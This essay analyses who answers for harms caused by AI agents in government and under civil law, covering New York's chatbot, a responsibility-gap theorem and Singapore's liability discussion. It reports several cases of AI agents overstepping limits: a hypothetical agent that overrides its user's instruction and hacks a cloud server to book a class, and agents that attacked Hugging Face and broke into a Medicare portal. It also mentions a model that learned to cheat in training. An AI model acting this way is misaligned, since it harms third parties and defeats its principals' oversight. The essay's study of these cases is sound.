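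Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system does not belong in that chain, even if it responds to incentives today, because its operator can change or delete whatever made it respond. They think this settles the matter whether or not a machine could be conscious. Switching off a faulty system is sensible, but it does not punish the system.

People may make the mistake anyway. They may take a shutdown for a penalty, or a system may seem responsible because it writes like a person. Both depend on choices somebody made, such as how human to make the interface seem, what records to keep and whose name to put on a decision. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that ethics sinks result from design decisions about both the technology and the institution, and they want any institution whose design allows one to count as "evidently negligent". They set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

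- clear and just lines of human accountability
- staff who can verify that the system they work with is functioning correctly
- no loss of the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law legitimately or to look after the long-term public interest

Air Canada made the clearest attempt to create an ethics sink when it suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. New York's officials never went that far. OTI made an excuse when it told the auditors that the output of generative AI may not always be consistent, but it did not claim that the chatbot was to blame. Everyone knew that the city ran the chatbot, and Adams answered for it in public, though poorly.

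An AI agent gives an institution more opportunities of this kind. "The system closed your case" sounds more like an explanation than "the website was wrong". An office can also do the reverse and blame a junior official who had no real control. Schmitz and Bryson use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The official with 200 claims a day could become one. Her name is on each decision, so there appears to be no gap, but holding her responsible would be unfair.

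Schmitz and Bryson are confident that officials can supervise AI systems properly. They say an official need not understand how a model works internally, because she can compare its inputs with its outputs. For instance, if a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, she can check the list against the documents. They hold that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy as long as its inputs and outputs remain readable to people.

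MyCity supports them, since OTI could have done the checks but neglected to. But "always" is too strong for AI agents. A letter that refuses a claim for suspected fraud may be readable and still wrong, because the right decision depends on facts about the family that aren't in the file. To check it, the official would have to investigate the claim again, so the agent would save her no work. An office can check a sample of such decisions, but it cannot check them all and keep the efficiency it bought the agent for.

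Schmitz and Bryson also say that an official may use an AI system's output to justify a decision, much as she would use a rule or a precedent, and that this removes nobody's responsibility. But somebody with authority adopted the rule, and the family's lawyer can read it and argue that it does not apply. An AI system's output in one case has no such standing, so an official who cites it must still give her own reason.

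They also warn that if one system replaces many officials, it may repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Officials differ in their moral outlook, so someone will question an instruction or report a wrong, which helps an institution notice its mistakes. OpenAI's agents showed how little an institution can count on software to do this, since none of the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human.

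### How citizens react when government delegates to AI

Citizens are the principals at the top of the chain. Wuttke and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to their position and single out three problems:

- **Assessability** is whether the principal can understand and evaluate how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency** concerns whether the principal can still take the task back once human staff have lost the skill or left.
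- **Contestability** is whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision and have it corrected.

The chatbot did reasonably well on the first two. Anyone could test its answers, and the city could remove it within days because the ordinary web pages were still there. An agent that had processed housing claims for five years would be much harder to remove, particularly if the officials who used to do the work had left. Assessability corresponds to assumption 4. Dependency is not among the six assumptions, because economists generally assume that a principal can dismiss an agent and hire another.

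Wuttke and colleagues expect early gains in speed and cost to encourage a government to use more AI, with the loss of control becoming visible only later. They call this "failure by success." They tested part of this idea with a survey experiment in Britain, registering the design and hypotheses before collecting data.

They recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, an online panel, to match the British population by sex, age and political affiliation. They excluded three who failed both attention checks, leaving 1,198. Each participant read three short texts in random order, about tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. Each text had five versions, and participants were shown one at random. One version described human officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it and the benefits this would bring. The other three described the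 same benefits, and each added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

After each text, participants said how much they trusted the government to act well and decide quickly, and how strongly they felt people were losing control over its decisions. They also said whether the state should use more AI or less.

| Version | Average trust in government | Average felt loss of control (1 to 7) |
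|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.5 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and limited contestability | below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and limited assessability | below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel somewhat less in control. Reading about the risks had a much larger effect. The share of participants who scored above the midpoint on the scale of lost control rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% with the dependency text. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted less AI in government. The pattern was similar for tax, welfare benefits and bail.

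Among those who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more AI. Only 23% of those who read about AI's benefits wanted more, perhaps because the text already described as much AI as they wanted. Wuttke and colleagues also report 45.4% for a quite different measure, which may be a coincidence or an error.

Wuttke and colleagues had also tested the texts on 301 other people to see whether each conveyed the intended problem. Readers of the dependency text agreed much more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI. The contestability text made people less confident that they could challenge an unfair state decision.

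The results show that people care about these problems once someone points them out, but not that the problems are worse with AI than with officials, because no version of the text described a human bureaucracy with the same faults. Reading about tax inspectors whose reasoning nobody can follow and whose decisions nobody can overturn might have lowered trust just as much. Failure by success also remains a prediction, because participants answered right after reading a hypothetical text and the experiment did not follow them over time.

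The control citizens feel they have can also differ from the control they actually have. A government could make them feel more in control by describing only a system's benefits, and they would then trust the system without being any better able to correct it. New York did something like this when it advertised the chatbot as a source of trusted information. An administrator would be wrong to treat the survey as advice on publicity.

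### Inspection, complaints and procedure

Legislatures have long had to control agencies that know more than they do. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of finding out what an agency is doing. A legislature can use "police patrols", which are routine audits, hearings and reports. Or it can rely on "fire alarms", which are complaints from people the agency has harmed and from groups that speak for them. Legislators often prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the monitoring.

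New York used both kinds of oversight on its chatbot. The alarm worked faster, since reporters found the false answers about six months after the launch, while the comptroller's audit came 21 months later. But the alarm came from journalists who set out to test the system, not from a waiter who had lost tips.

A local law also requires city agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools every year, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists a record number of them. For the 2023 report, agencies had to provide details including each tool's purpose, vendor, training data and date of first use, but not how often it was wrong or how many people had complained. The report therefore listed the chatbot as a beta service that gave information to residents and businesses, without indicating that the information might be false. The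 Office of Technology & Innovation managed the reporting and also ran the chatbot.

New York State's comptroller found in August 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them. Risk assessments were partly voluntary, and agencies reported on themselves, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive adds that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city council has passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to evaluate such tools and take complaints. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more.

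Inspections and complaints catch different errors. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 housing claims a month and wrongly refuses 100 of them. If one wronged family in 20 complains, the office receives five complaints and may treat them as isolated mistakes. An inspector who reviews 200 claims at random can expect to find two wrongful refusals. Neither number would seem alarming. But if every refusal gives its reason and explains how to appeal, and one wronged family in four complains as a result, the office receives 25 complaints, many of which probably cite the same reason.

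Procedure therefore makes complaints more useful. This is much of the purpose of administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions. In the United States it generally requires an agency to stay within the powers the legislature gave it and to announce major rules in advance so that people can object. An agency must usually also hear from people whose rights it affects, keep a record and give reasons. A court can set aside a decision that doesn't meet these requirements.

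There is a good case for applying the same model to AI agents that work for government. The rules on what an agent may decide would be public, the agent would leave a record of each case, and a person with authority to reverse the result could hear appeals. When a court annuls a refusal, the family's claim is reconsidered whether a clerk or a machine refused it. Annulment therefore works even where assumptions 1 and 6 fail.

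The duty to give reasons transfers less well to language models. When an official explains a refusal, she is committed to that explanation, and a court can compare it with the record. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached a decision, so an office could formally meet the requirement with text that doesn't explain why the family was refused. The remedy is to test whether the stated reason affected the decision, for instance by changing the income figure in a copy of the file and checking whether the outcome changes.

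Courts also act slowly, and a reversal a year later does little for a family that has lost its home. For such decisions, an office would have to require approval before the agent acts. And administrative law binds public bodies, so it could govern an agent that Services Australia used, but not the one that OpenAI unintentionally sent into Services Australia's Medicare portal.

### Duties an administrator cannot pass on

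An office can pay a vendor to build, host and test a system and to keep its records. But some duties stay with the office because they depend on knowledge or authority that only the office has.

The decision to use the system for a particular task is one of them. Nuvalence's co-founder recalled that Kim's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" when concerns came up. A vendor who wants the contract is unlikely to argue against using the system. Somebody in the office has to ask what happens to a person who relies on a wrong answer, and whether that person could discover the error in time.

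The office also has to judge whether the results are right under its own rules. A vendor can measure speed, cost and how often users click thumbs-down, but it doesn't know housing law as well as the department does, and it has an interest in reporting good figures. OTI's dispute with the auditors suggests that the staff who run a system should not be the only ones to evaluate it, even when they are public employees.

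People affected by a decision need reasons from the office and a way to reach an official who can change it. A disclaimer does not replace either. New York told business owners to double-check the chatbot's answers, which was fair warning to the owners but did nothing for their waiters. An AI agent may act without first giving anyone an answer to check. European Union law makes some of these obligations legally binding on public deployers.

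Finally, the office must be able to stop the system and carry on without it. To do that, it has to keep some staff who can still do the work by hand, and pay them even in years when the agent seems to make them unnecessary. An official at the desk can't arrange that, and she can't give herself more than two and a half minutes per claim. Those duties belong to the head of the agency and the legislature that sets its budget, and requiring a human signature on every decision doesn't fulfill them.

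## A theorem on when no single party can be held responsible

Even if an office tests its AI agent, keeps trained staff and hears every appeal, the agent may still harm someone in a way nobody there expected. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is responsible for such a harm. In April 2026 two researchers released a preprint that states the question mathematically. They claim to prove that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among the people and machines involved can meet four basic conditions.

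### The philosophers' gap

People usually hold a machine's operator responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and its manufacturer if it does not. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that the manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after the sale. In one of his cases, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn. Because such a machine learns by trial and error, its mistakes are not defects. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

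Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, he finds no satisfactory way to blame its designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. A just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that armies already distribute responsibility through the chain of command.

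Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame, because everyone has a legitimate excuse. An automated car crashes, and no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from a program.
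- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because private contractors now make choices that officials used to make.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. The New York officials who met concerns about their chatbot by asking how to get to yes are an example.

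All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long produced harms to which so many people contributed that no one person deserves the blame. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem worse by adding participants and making the process harder to understand.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that gaps in blame may occur but doubts that they matter much. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes him as writing that "we need not be too concerned about them". Königs argues that a gap arises only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A careless manufacturer remains blameworthy, so manufacturers still have a reason to be careful even if nobody can be blamed for some harms.

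Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. That shows only that the word "gap" carries disapproval, and Königs could describe the same cases with another word. Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does, because its actions have no causal link to its makers. But no AI agent in use fits this description. OpenAI, for instance, could have measured and corrected the tendency to cheat that its research model picked up in training. Königs has the better argument about the agents now in use, provided somebody can tell careful developers from careless ones.

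Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They would rather ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

### Four axioms and a feedback loop

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace this argument with a proof. They model a group of people and AI agents whose actions affect one another, and give each member a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. Although they write of "single-locus" accountability, several members may hold shares at once. They require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

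- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its own action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given the member's action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member has a share above some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

They also define four measures of an AI agent's autonomy, each between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose. (With 20 possible actions, "very unlikely" means a probability of 2.5% or less.) Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once one knows the supervisor's beliefs. Evaluative autonomy measures how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's, and social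 autonomy measures how much of the agent's communication it starts itself.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem uses only the product of executive and epistemic autonomy, so an agent that shares its principal's goals can have the same score as one that opposes them. Principal-agent theory starts from conflicting interests, but they don't affect this threshold. The theorem is about what people can know, so it bears on assumption 4.

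The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one machine. Suppose an AI agent drafts a decision on a housing claim, an official corrects it, and the agent adjusts its next draft to her corrections. They form a loop because each influences the other. If the official only received drafts and decided, there would be no loop.

Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in such a loop, and |C| the number of people and machines in the smallest loop. According to the theorem, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms if

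Λ > 1 − 1/|C|

If the housing agent has an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.7, its score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two. If every correction went through a second official before it reached the agent, the smallest loop would have three members, and 0.56 would be below the new threshold of about 0.67.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can influence. By Attributability, everyone else's share of responsibility for it is zero. Tibebu and Shemtaga then argue that no member of the loop can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each has to predict at least one other member whose reasoning is partly hidden. In the example, this limit is 0.44.

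By Foreseeability, the official and the agent can each bear at most 0.44 of the responsibility, or 0.88 together. Completeness requires the shares to total 1, so the remaining 0.12 cannot be assigned to anyone. In general, the shares can total 1 only if |C| × (1 − Λ) is at least 1, and rearranging this gives the threshold.

| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold | Most they can bear together if Λ is 0.56 |
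|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.40 |

The contradiction therefore arises from a cap on each share and a total that the shares must reach. Non-vacuity plays no part in it, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. Given the caps, the rest is arithmetic, so the result depends on whether foresight is the right cap and whether autonomy lowers it.

### Foresight and probability

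The Foreseeability axiom treats an unlikely harm as an unforeseen one. Suppose an official, working alone and without any AI, applies a rule that she knows will wrongly stop payments to one family in fifty. The probability of harm in any one case is 0.02, so under the axiom she can bear only 2% of the responsibility when a family is harmed. If nobody else influenced the outcome, the other 98% belongs to no one. Most people would say that knowing the risk makes her more responsible.

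Tibebu and Shemtaga base this axiom partly on proportional liability, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that it caused the harm, but the axiom uses a different probability. If a factory's smoke makes one neighbour in a thousand ill, and there is a 60% chance that a sick neighbour's illness came from the smoke, proportional liability makes the factory pay 60% of the damages. Under the axiom, its share could not exceed 0.1%.

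The same difficulty undermines their claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. To construct one, they divide each member's foresight by the total foresight of all members. This keeps everyone under the cap only if the total is at least 1, an assumption they take from a legal test of causation rather than derive from the model. In the example of the official working alone, the total is 0.02, and the axioms clash without any machine or feedback loop.

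The limit of 1 − Λ also has a flaw. Someone who cannot see into an agent's reasoning may learn little about what it will do next, but can still rely on what they knew beforehand, just as a forecaster without instruments can be 95% sure of a dry day in the desert. Tibebu and Shemtaga include the probability based on this prior knowledge at one step in their appendix but omit it from the final limit.

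The official and her agent have a score Λ of 0.56, so under the limit she may give a probability of at most 0.44 to the agent wrongly stopping a payment. The same two parties influence whether the payment correctly continues, so she may give that at most 0.44 as well. If those are the only two outcomes, their probabilities must add up to 1, but the limit allows a total of at most 0.88. The same contradiction arises whenever Λ is above 0.5, and every threshold is at least 0.5 because a loop has at least two members. The limit is therefore false for every system above the threshold when the outcome has only two types. With more types, the probabilities can add up to 1, but the starting probability is still missing. Responsibility may still be left over in systems above the threshold, but possibly only because the harm is rare.

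### Who is in the loop

The threshold rises as loops grow, so responsibility becomes easier to assign when more people take part. In the housing example, sending corrections through a second official made a legitimate division of responsibility possible, although neither official understood the agent any better. This result contrasts with the problem of many hands, where adding people makes responsibility harder to assign because each can blame the others.

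Software can also hold shares of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe an invented hospital in which a physician, a diagnostic program and a treatment program form a loop with a score of 0.175, which they count as safely below the threshold. But the physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, so at least 0.175 must go to the two programs, which cannot answer to anyone (assumption 6). If only people can hold shares, a loop with one person in it fails at any score above zero, so the threshold is far too lenient.

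A developer gets no share of responsibility because the proof uses an outcome that nobody outside the loop can influence. But a developer that trained the agent has influenced almost everything the agent does (assumption 3). If the model counted training as an action, the proof could not use that outcome. The missing 0.12 in the housing example could then go to the developer, as long as the developer could foresee the harm with probability at least 0.12.

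The theorem also does not apply when machines act with no person in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga call such systems governable at any level of autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to be such systems. The theorem would likewise stop applying to an office that dismissed the official who corrects its agent, but the dismissal would hardly make it easier to answer for the agent's conduct.

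### Three thousand invented systems

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their result on 3,000 computer-generated groups, each with five people and five AI agents. A program drew each group's autonomy scores and connections at random, then calculated its threshold and the responsibility left over. Some responsibility was left over in every group above its threshold and in no group below it.

The result was almost certain because the program calculated the remainder with the theorem's own formula, 1 − |C| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above 1 − 1/|C|. Running the program 3,000 times can reveal a programming error, but it cannot show that autonomy limits foresight or that the axioms are fair. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments test only internal consistency, and that the next step is to measure autonomy in systems that companies use.

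A more informative simulation would let the members of each loop act, record how well each could predict the result, and only then look for shares that satisfy the axioms. It could have exposed the missing starting probability.

### Liability without the axioms

Courts and legislatures often assign liability in ways that break one of the axioms.

| Rule | Who pays | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
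| Strict liability | A party that caused the harm, even if it was careful and could not have expected it | Foreseeability |
| Vicarious liability | An employer, for an employee's wrong | Attributability, because the employer's own conduct need not have contributed, and often Foreseeability |
| Joint and several liability | Any one of several responsible parties, for the whole loss | Completeness, because two full shares add up to 2, and usually Foreseeability |
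| No liability | The victim, or society through taxes and insurance | Completeness |

Accepting that some losses are nobody's fault is an old solution. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reject Completeness for the same reason. When nobody is at fault for a harm, there is no blame to distribute.

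Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness partly by citing joint and several liability as evidence that the law rejects partial allocation. The doctrine does protect victims from partial payment, but it does so by allowing each defendant's share to exceed what the axioms permit. Elsewhere they describe it as a precedent for sharing responsibility above the threshold, which is a better use of it. They also propose giving shares to groups as well as individuals, but leave the details to a later paper.

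Suppose the housing agent wrongly refuses a claim and the family loses $10,000. Under the theorem's limits, the official's side owes at most $4,400. The agent is responsible for another $4,400 but has no money, and nobody is responsible for the remaining $1,200. If the office and the developer are jointly liable, the family can collect the full $10,000 from either, and whichever pays can then try to recover part of it from the other.

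This arrangement gives the office and the developer a reason to check each other's work. It can also be unfair, because if the developer is bankrupt or its contract excludes such claims, the office pays for a fault it may have had no way to find. Taxpayers then bear the loss, though they can absorb it better than one family can.

There is good reason for the developer to share responsibility. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that an AI agent's choices depend on its attitude to risk as well as on its goals and beliefs. Two agents may agree that a shortcut saves an hour and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a family's file, yet only one of them takes it. If the developer set that attitude and the administrator knows nothing about it, the developer is better placed to prevent the loss.

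People can also accept responsibility voluntarily. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague propose that those involved in using opaque medical AI take on some moral responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, a developer that promises in advance to compensate victims is bonding, which the AI agent cannot do. But the companies most likely to cause harm have the least reason to volunteer, so voluntary responsibility can supplement a legal duty but not replace it.

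None of these rules closes all four gaps described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who call the belief that new liability rules are enough "legal solutionism". A family that receives $10,000 may still not know why the agent refused its claim, and the engineers who built the agent may be no more careful if an insurer pays.

### If the theorem is right about its model

If the theorem's limit on foresight holds for a real system, it most clearly affects the official who reviews the agent's work. In the example, she can fairly bear at most 44% of the responsibility, so an employer that held her responsible for everything she signed would be treating her as a moral crumple zone.

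Administrators could lower the agent's autonomy, accept that nobody will bear some of the responsibility, or make someone answer for more than they caused or foresaw. A small reduction in autonomy may be enough. If the office limited the agent to a narrower set of actions, executive autonomy might fall from 0.8 to 0.7, and the score to 0.49. If better records helped the official predict what the agent believes, epistemic autonomy might fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and the score to 0.48. Either change would bring a loop of two below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but by their definition greater transparency lowers autonomy, so it can help in practice.

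They also suggest breaking small loops by preventing an agent from adapting to its reviewers while a decision is under way. But the agent may then repeat a mistake the official has just corrected.

An administrator would have trouble telling whether her system was above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga estimate that if each measure of autonomy may be off by 0.05, the score may be off by about 0.1. The housing agent's true score could then be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.66, on either side of the threshold of 0.5. They advise treating such a system as above the threshold.

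Developers would have to supply much of the information for these measurements, since an office cannot easily find out what a model believes or how its beliefs are likely to change. But a legislature should not adopt the theorem's way of allocating shares, because it would exempt developers from responsibility for exactly the harms the theorem is about.

An office also could not use the theorem as an excuse, which would turn it into an ethics sink. An administrator who learns that her system is above the threshold, and deploys it anyway, knows that it may cause harm for which nobody will fully answer. She can be responsible for that decision even if she could not have predicted the particular harm. The office and the developer should also settle, before deployment, who will pay for such harm. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* observes that an AI agent can merge several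 decision points into one continuous run, and by the time a person sees the result it may be too late to intervene. The office and the developer can agree in their contract who compensates a family when neither was at fault, but if they do not, only a law can give the family a right to the money.

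## Tracing fault in Singapore, naming the responsible party in Britain

A stranger whom an AI agent harms has no contract with its deployer or developer, so any compensation depends on the law. A court can look for the party at fault after the event, a method that a group of lawyers in Singapore tested on an invented case in 2026. A legislature can also decide in advance who will be responsible, as the British Parliament has done for self-driving vehicles.

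### The midnight class

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies to discuss liability for AI agents. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from a consumer organisation. IMDA's resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), covers civil claims and makes no specific policy recommendations.

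In the paper's main example, Company Y sells an AI agent that operates a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Alice uses it as a personal assistant. She gives it a link to a document, stored by a cloud company called Z, that contains her phone number and card details. Whenever she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

One day Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data. The hack prolongs the outage and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep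 and the class might fill up.

Z and the people whose documents leaked want compensation. The leak victims have no contract with Alice, Y or the model's developer, so they would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them a type of loss that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

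### A claim against each party

The duty of care is an obstacle to most of these claims. In Singapore it requires foreseeable damage and proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides. Y did not know of the people whose documents leaked, and if it owes them a duty, it may owe one to everybody with a file on a server. Some members of the group replied that a company with more control over an agent should have its potential victims in mind. Companies also sell agents for large-scale use and routinely fix weaknesses in them, which suggests that they accept some responsibility for outsiders.

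The model developer had the most control over the agent's basic behaviour. It could have trained the model to follow users' instructions more reliably and to refuse illegal acts, and could have warned Y about known failings. But a claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more, and there is no settled standard for judging that. Causation would also be hard to prove. The agent's reasoning suggests that it overrode Alice's instruction rather than missing it, which is evidence that the model was the cause. But that reasoning may not have produced the action, and Y's software may have contributed.

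A separate company supplied the tool that turned the model's choices into clicks. The tool worked correctly, so a claim against its maker would probably fail for lack of a breach. The claim might succeed if the agent had gone through a website that was known to be harmful and that the toolmaker could have blocked.

Y, which built the agent, is a better target. It chose the model and the tools, and it could have tested whether the agent broke the law when something blocked its task. It could also have built an approval step into the software, so that Alice's protection did not depend on a sentence in her instructions. If Y did neither, the claim for breach is fairly strong. Y warned Alice in its terms that the agent might act unexpectedly and said that she was responsible for what it did. The terms might limit what Y owes her, but the leak victims never saw them, just as New York's waiters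 never saw the warning on the city's chatbot.

In the example, Y sells directly to Alice, so no separate business deploys the agent. If Alice's employer had instead bought the agent for its staff, the employer would decide which files the agent could open, what it could change and when a person had to approve its actions. A claim against the employer would be plausible if it had given the agent far more access than booking classes required, or had never tested it. The claim would be much weaker if the employer had bought a finished product with no setting that could have prevented the hack.

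Z is mainly a claimant, but the leak victims could sue it too. They had entrusted their documents to Z, so proximity is easiest to establish in a claim against it. In the example, Z's security met industry standards, so a breach of duty would be hard to show. If its security had been poor, Z might owe the victims money and recover less for its own losses. The group also asked whether companies like Z should now take precautions against AI agents in particular, such as tests that only humans can pass.

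Alice seems to have done what a reasonable user without technical training would do. She could have watched the agent work, but then she might as well have booked the class herself. Causation would also be hard to prove in a claim against her, because the agent disregarded the instruction she gave, and a better one might have made no difference.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would place more responsibility on Alice. He argues that whoever accepts and uses the output of an autonomous system is responsible for that choice, so the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. This argument fits the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court punished two lawyers and their firm after the lawyers relied on legal decisions that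 ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers could have looked up the decisions before filing, but Alice had no output to check because the agent never showed her its plan.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the hack

Even a careless defendant is liable only for foreseeable types of harm, but it can be liable without having foreseen how the harm would happen. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to trade can foresee financial loss from bad trades. If the agent instead causes losses by stealing from other people's accounts, the type of harm is still financial loss. By the same reasoning, Y might be liable for a data leak it could have foreseen, even if it never imagined a hack.

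Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how far to apply this reasoning. Some thought everyone involved already knows that AI agents behave unexpectedly and has accepted the risk. Others thought hacking a server was far out of proportion to booking a class. A general expectation that something will go wrong is not enough, because the legal test concerns a particular type of harm.

The technology chief of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, retold the example in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* and wrote that nobody could have predicted the hack. That claim is much less convincing after the events of June and July 2026. OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal did almost the same thing when it could not get the data it was looking for. A company that now sells a similar agent would find it hard to call such a break-in unforeseeable. Foreseeability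 gets easier to establish as incidents become public, but this does not help the victims of the earliest incidents.

Courts also sometimes need to know what a person knew or intended. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), B2C2's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a fault at the exchange, Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's highest court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held the trades binding. A minority would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error.

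The majority's approach works for a program that always follows fixed rules. But an AI agent may do something its programmer never considered, and the group worried that companies could then avoid liability by saying they had not intended it. Negligence is more useful to victims here because it depends on what the company should have done and does not require intent.

Most members thought existing law could deal with many cases. They were less confident about cases in which the agent caused harm even though everyone had taken reasonable care. These cases are the legal side of a responsibility gap, and the victim bears the loss unless a new rule applies.

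Some members looked to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. It held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land is liable if it escapes, even if they were careful. Other members doubted that an AI personal assistant is dangerous in that sense. Singapore's product liability law does not cover losses from AI, whereas the European Union has extended its own law to defective software.

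### Fault in choosing and supervising an agent

The user or employer who delegates a task may also be at fault for how they delegate it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply American law to this problem. A principal is liable for negligent selection if it carelessly chooses an agent that then harms a third party. For instance, a shop might send out a delivery worker it knows drinks heavily, who then assaults a customer. Negligent supervision means failing to train or monitor the agent properly. In both cases, the principal is liable for its own fault, unlike in vicarious liability.

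Gabison and Xian say that supervision should depend on the risks of the task, so an AI agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. Task risk is a poor guide for general-purpose agents, whose supervisors also have to consider the agent's skills and access. In the midnight class example, booking the class was an almost harmless task, and the damage came from what the agent was able to do while carrying it out.

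Vicarious liability would spare victims from having to trace fault, but it could make Alice pay for a hack she had tried to prevent. A court would also have to extend the doctrine, because the doctrine requires an agent that can commit a wrong, and the Restatement treats software as an instrument. Gabison and Xian discuss another principle, taken from economics, under which liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Alice could have avoided this one only by staying awake or not using the agent, while Y or the model developer could have tested and restricted the agent once, for all its users.

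Companies may resist such a rule because they cannot predict what their customers will do with an agent. Gabison and Xian answer that companies can divide the risk by contract if legislators and courts first make clear who is liable when there is no contract. A clear rule also gives the weaker party a starting point for negotiation.

Gabison and Xian give an example in which several AI agents act together. A security company's AI agent detects a burglar at a chemical factory and requests a drone from another company's AI system. The drone goes out of control and falls on a passer-by's car, and she sues the factory owner and both companies. No person took part in the decision to send the drone. Gabison and Xian do not say who should win, but they explain two doctrines that would help her. If a court cannot separate the causes, it may hold the defendants jointly and severally liable. It may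 also infer carelessness from the accident itself, since drones do not normally fall when their operators take care.

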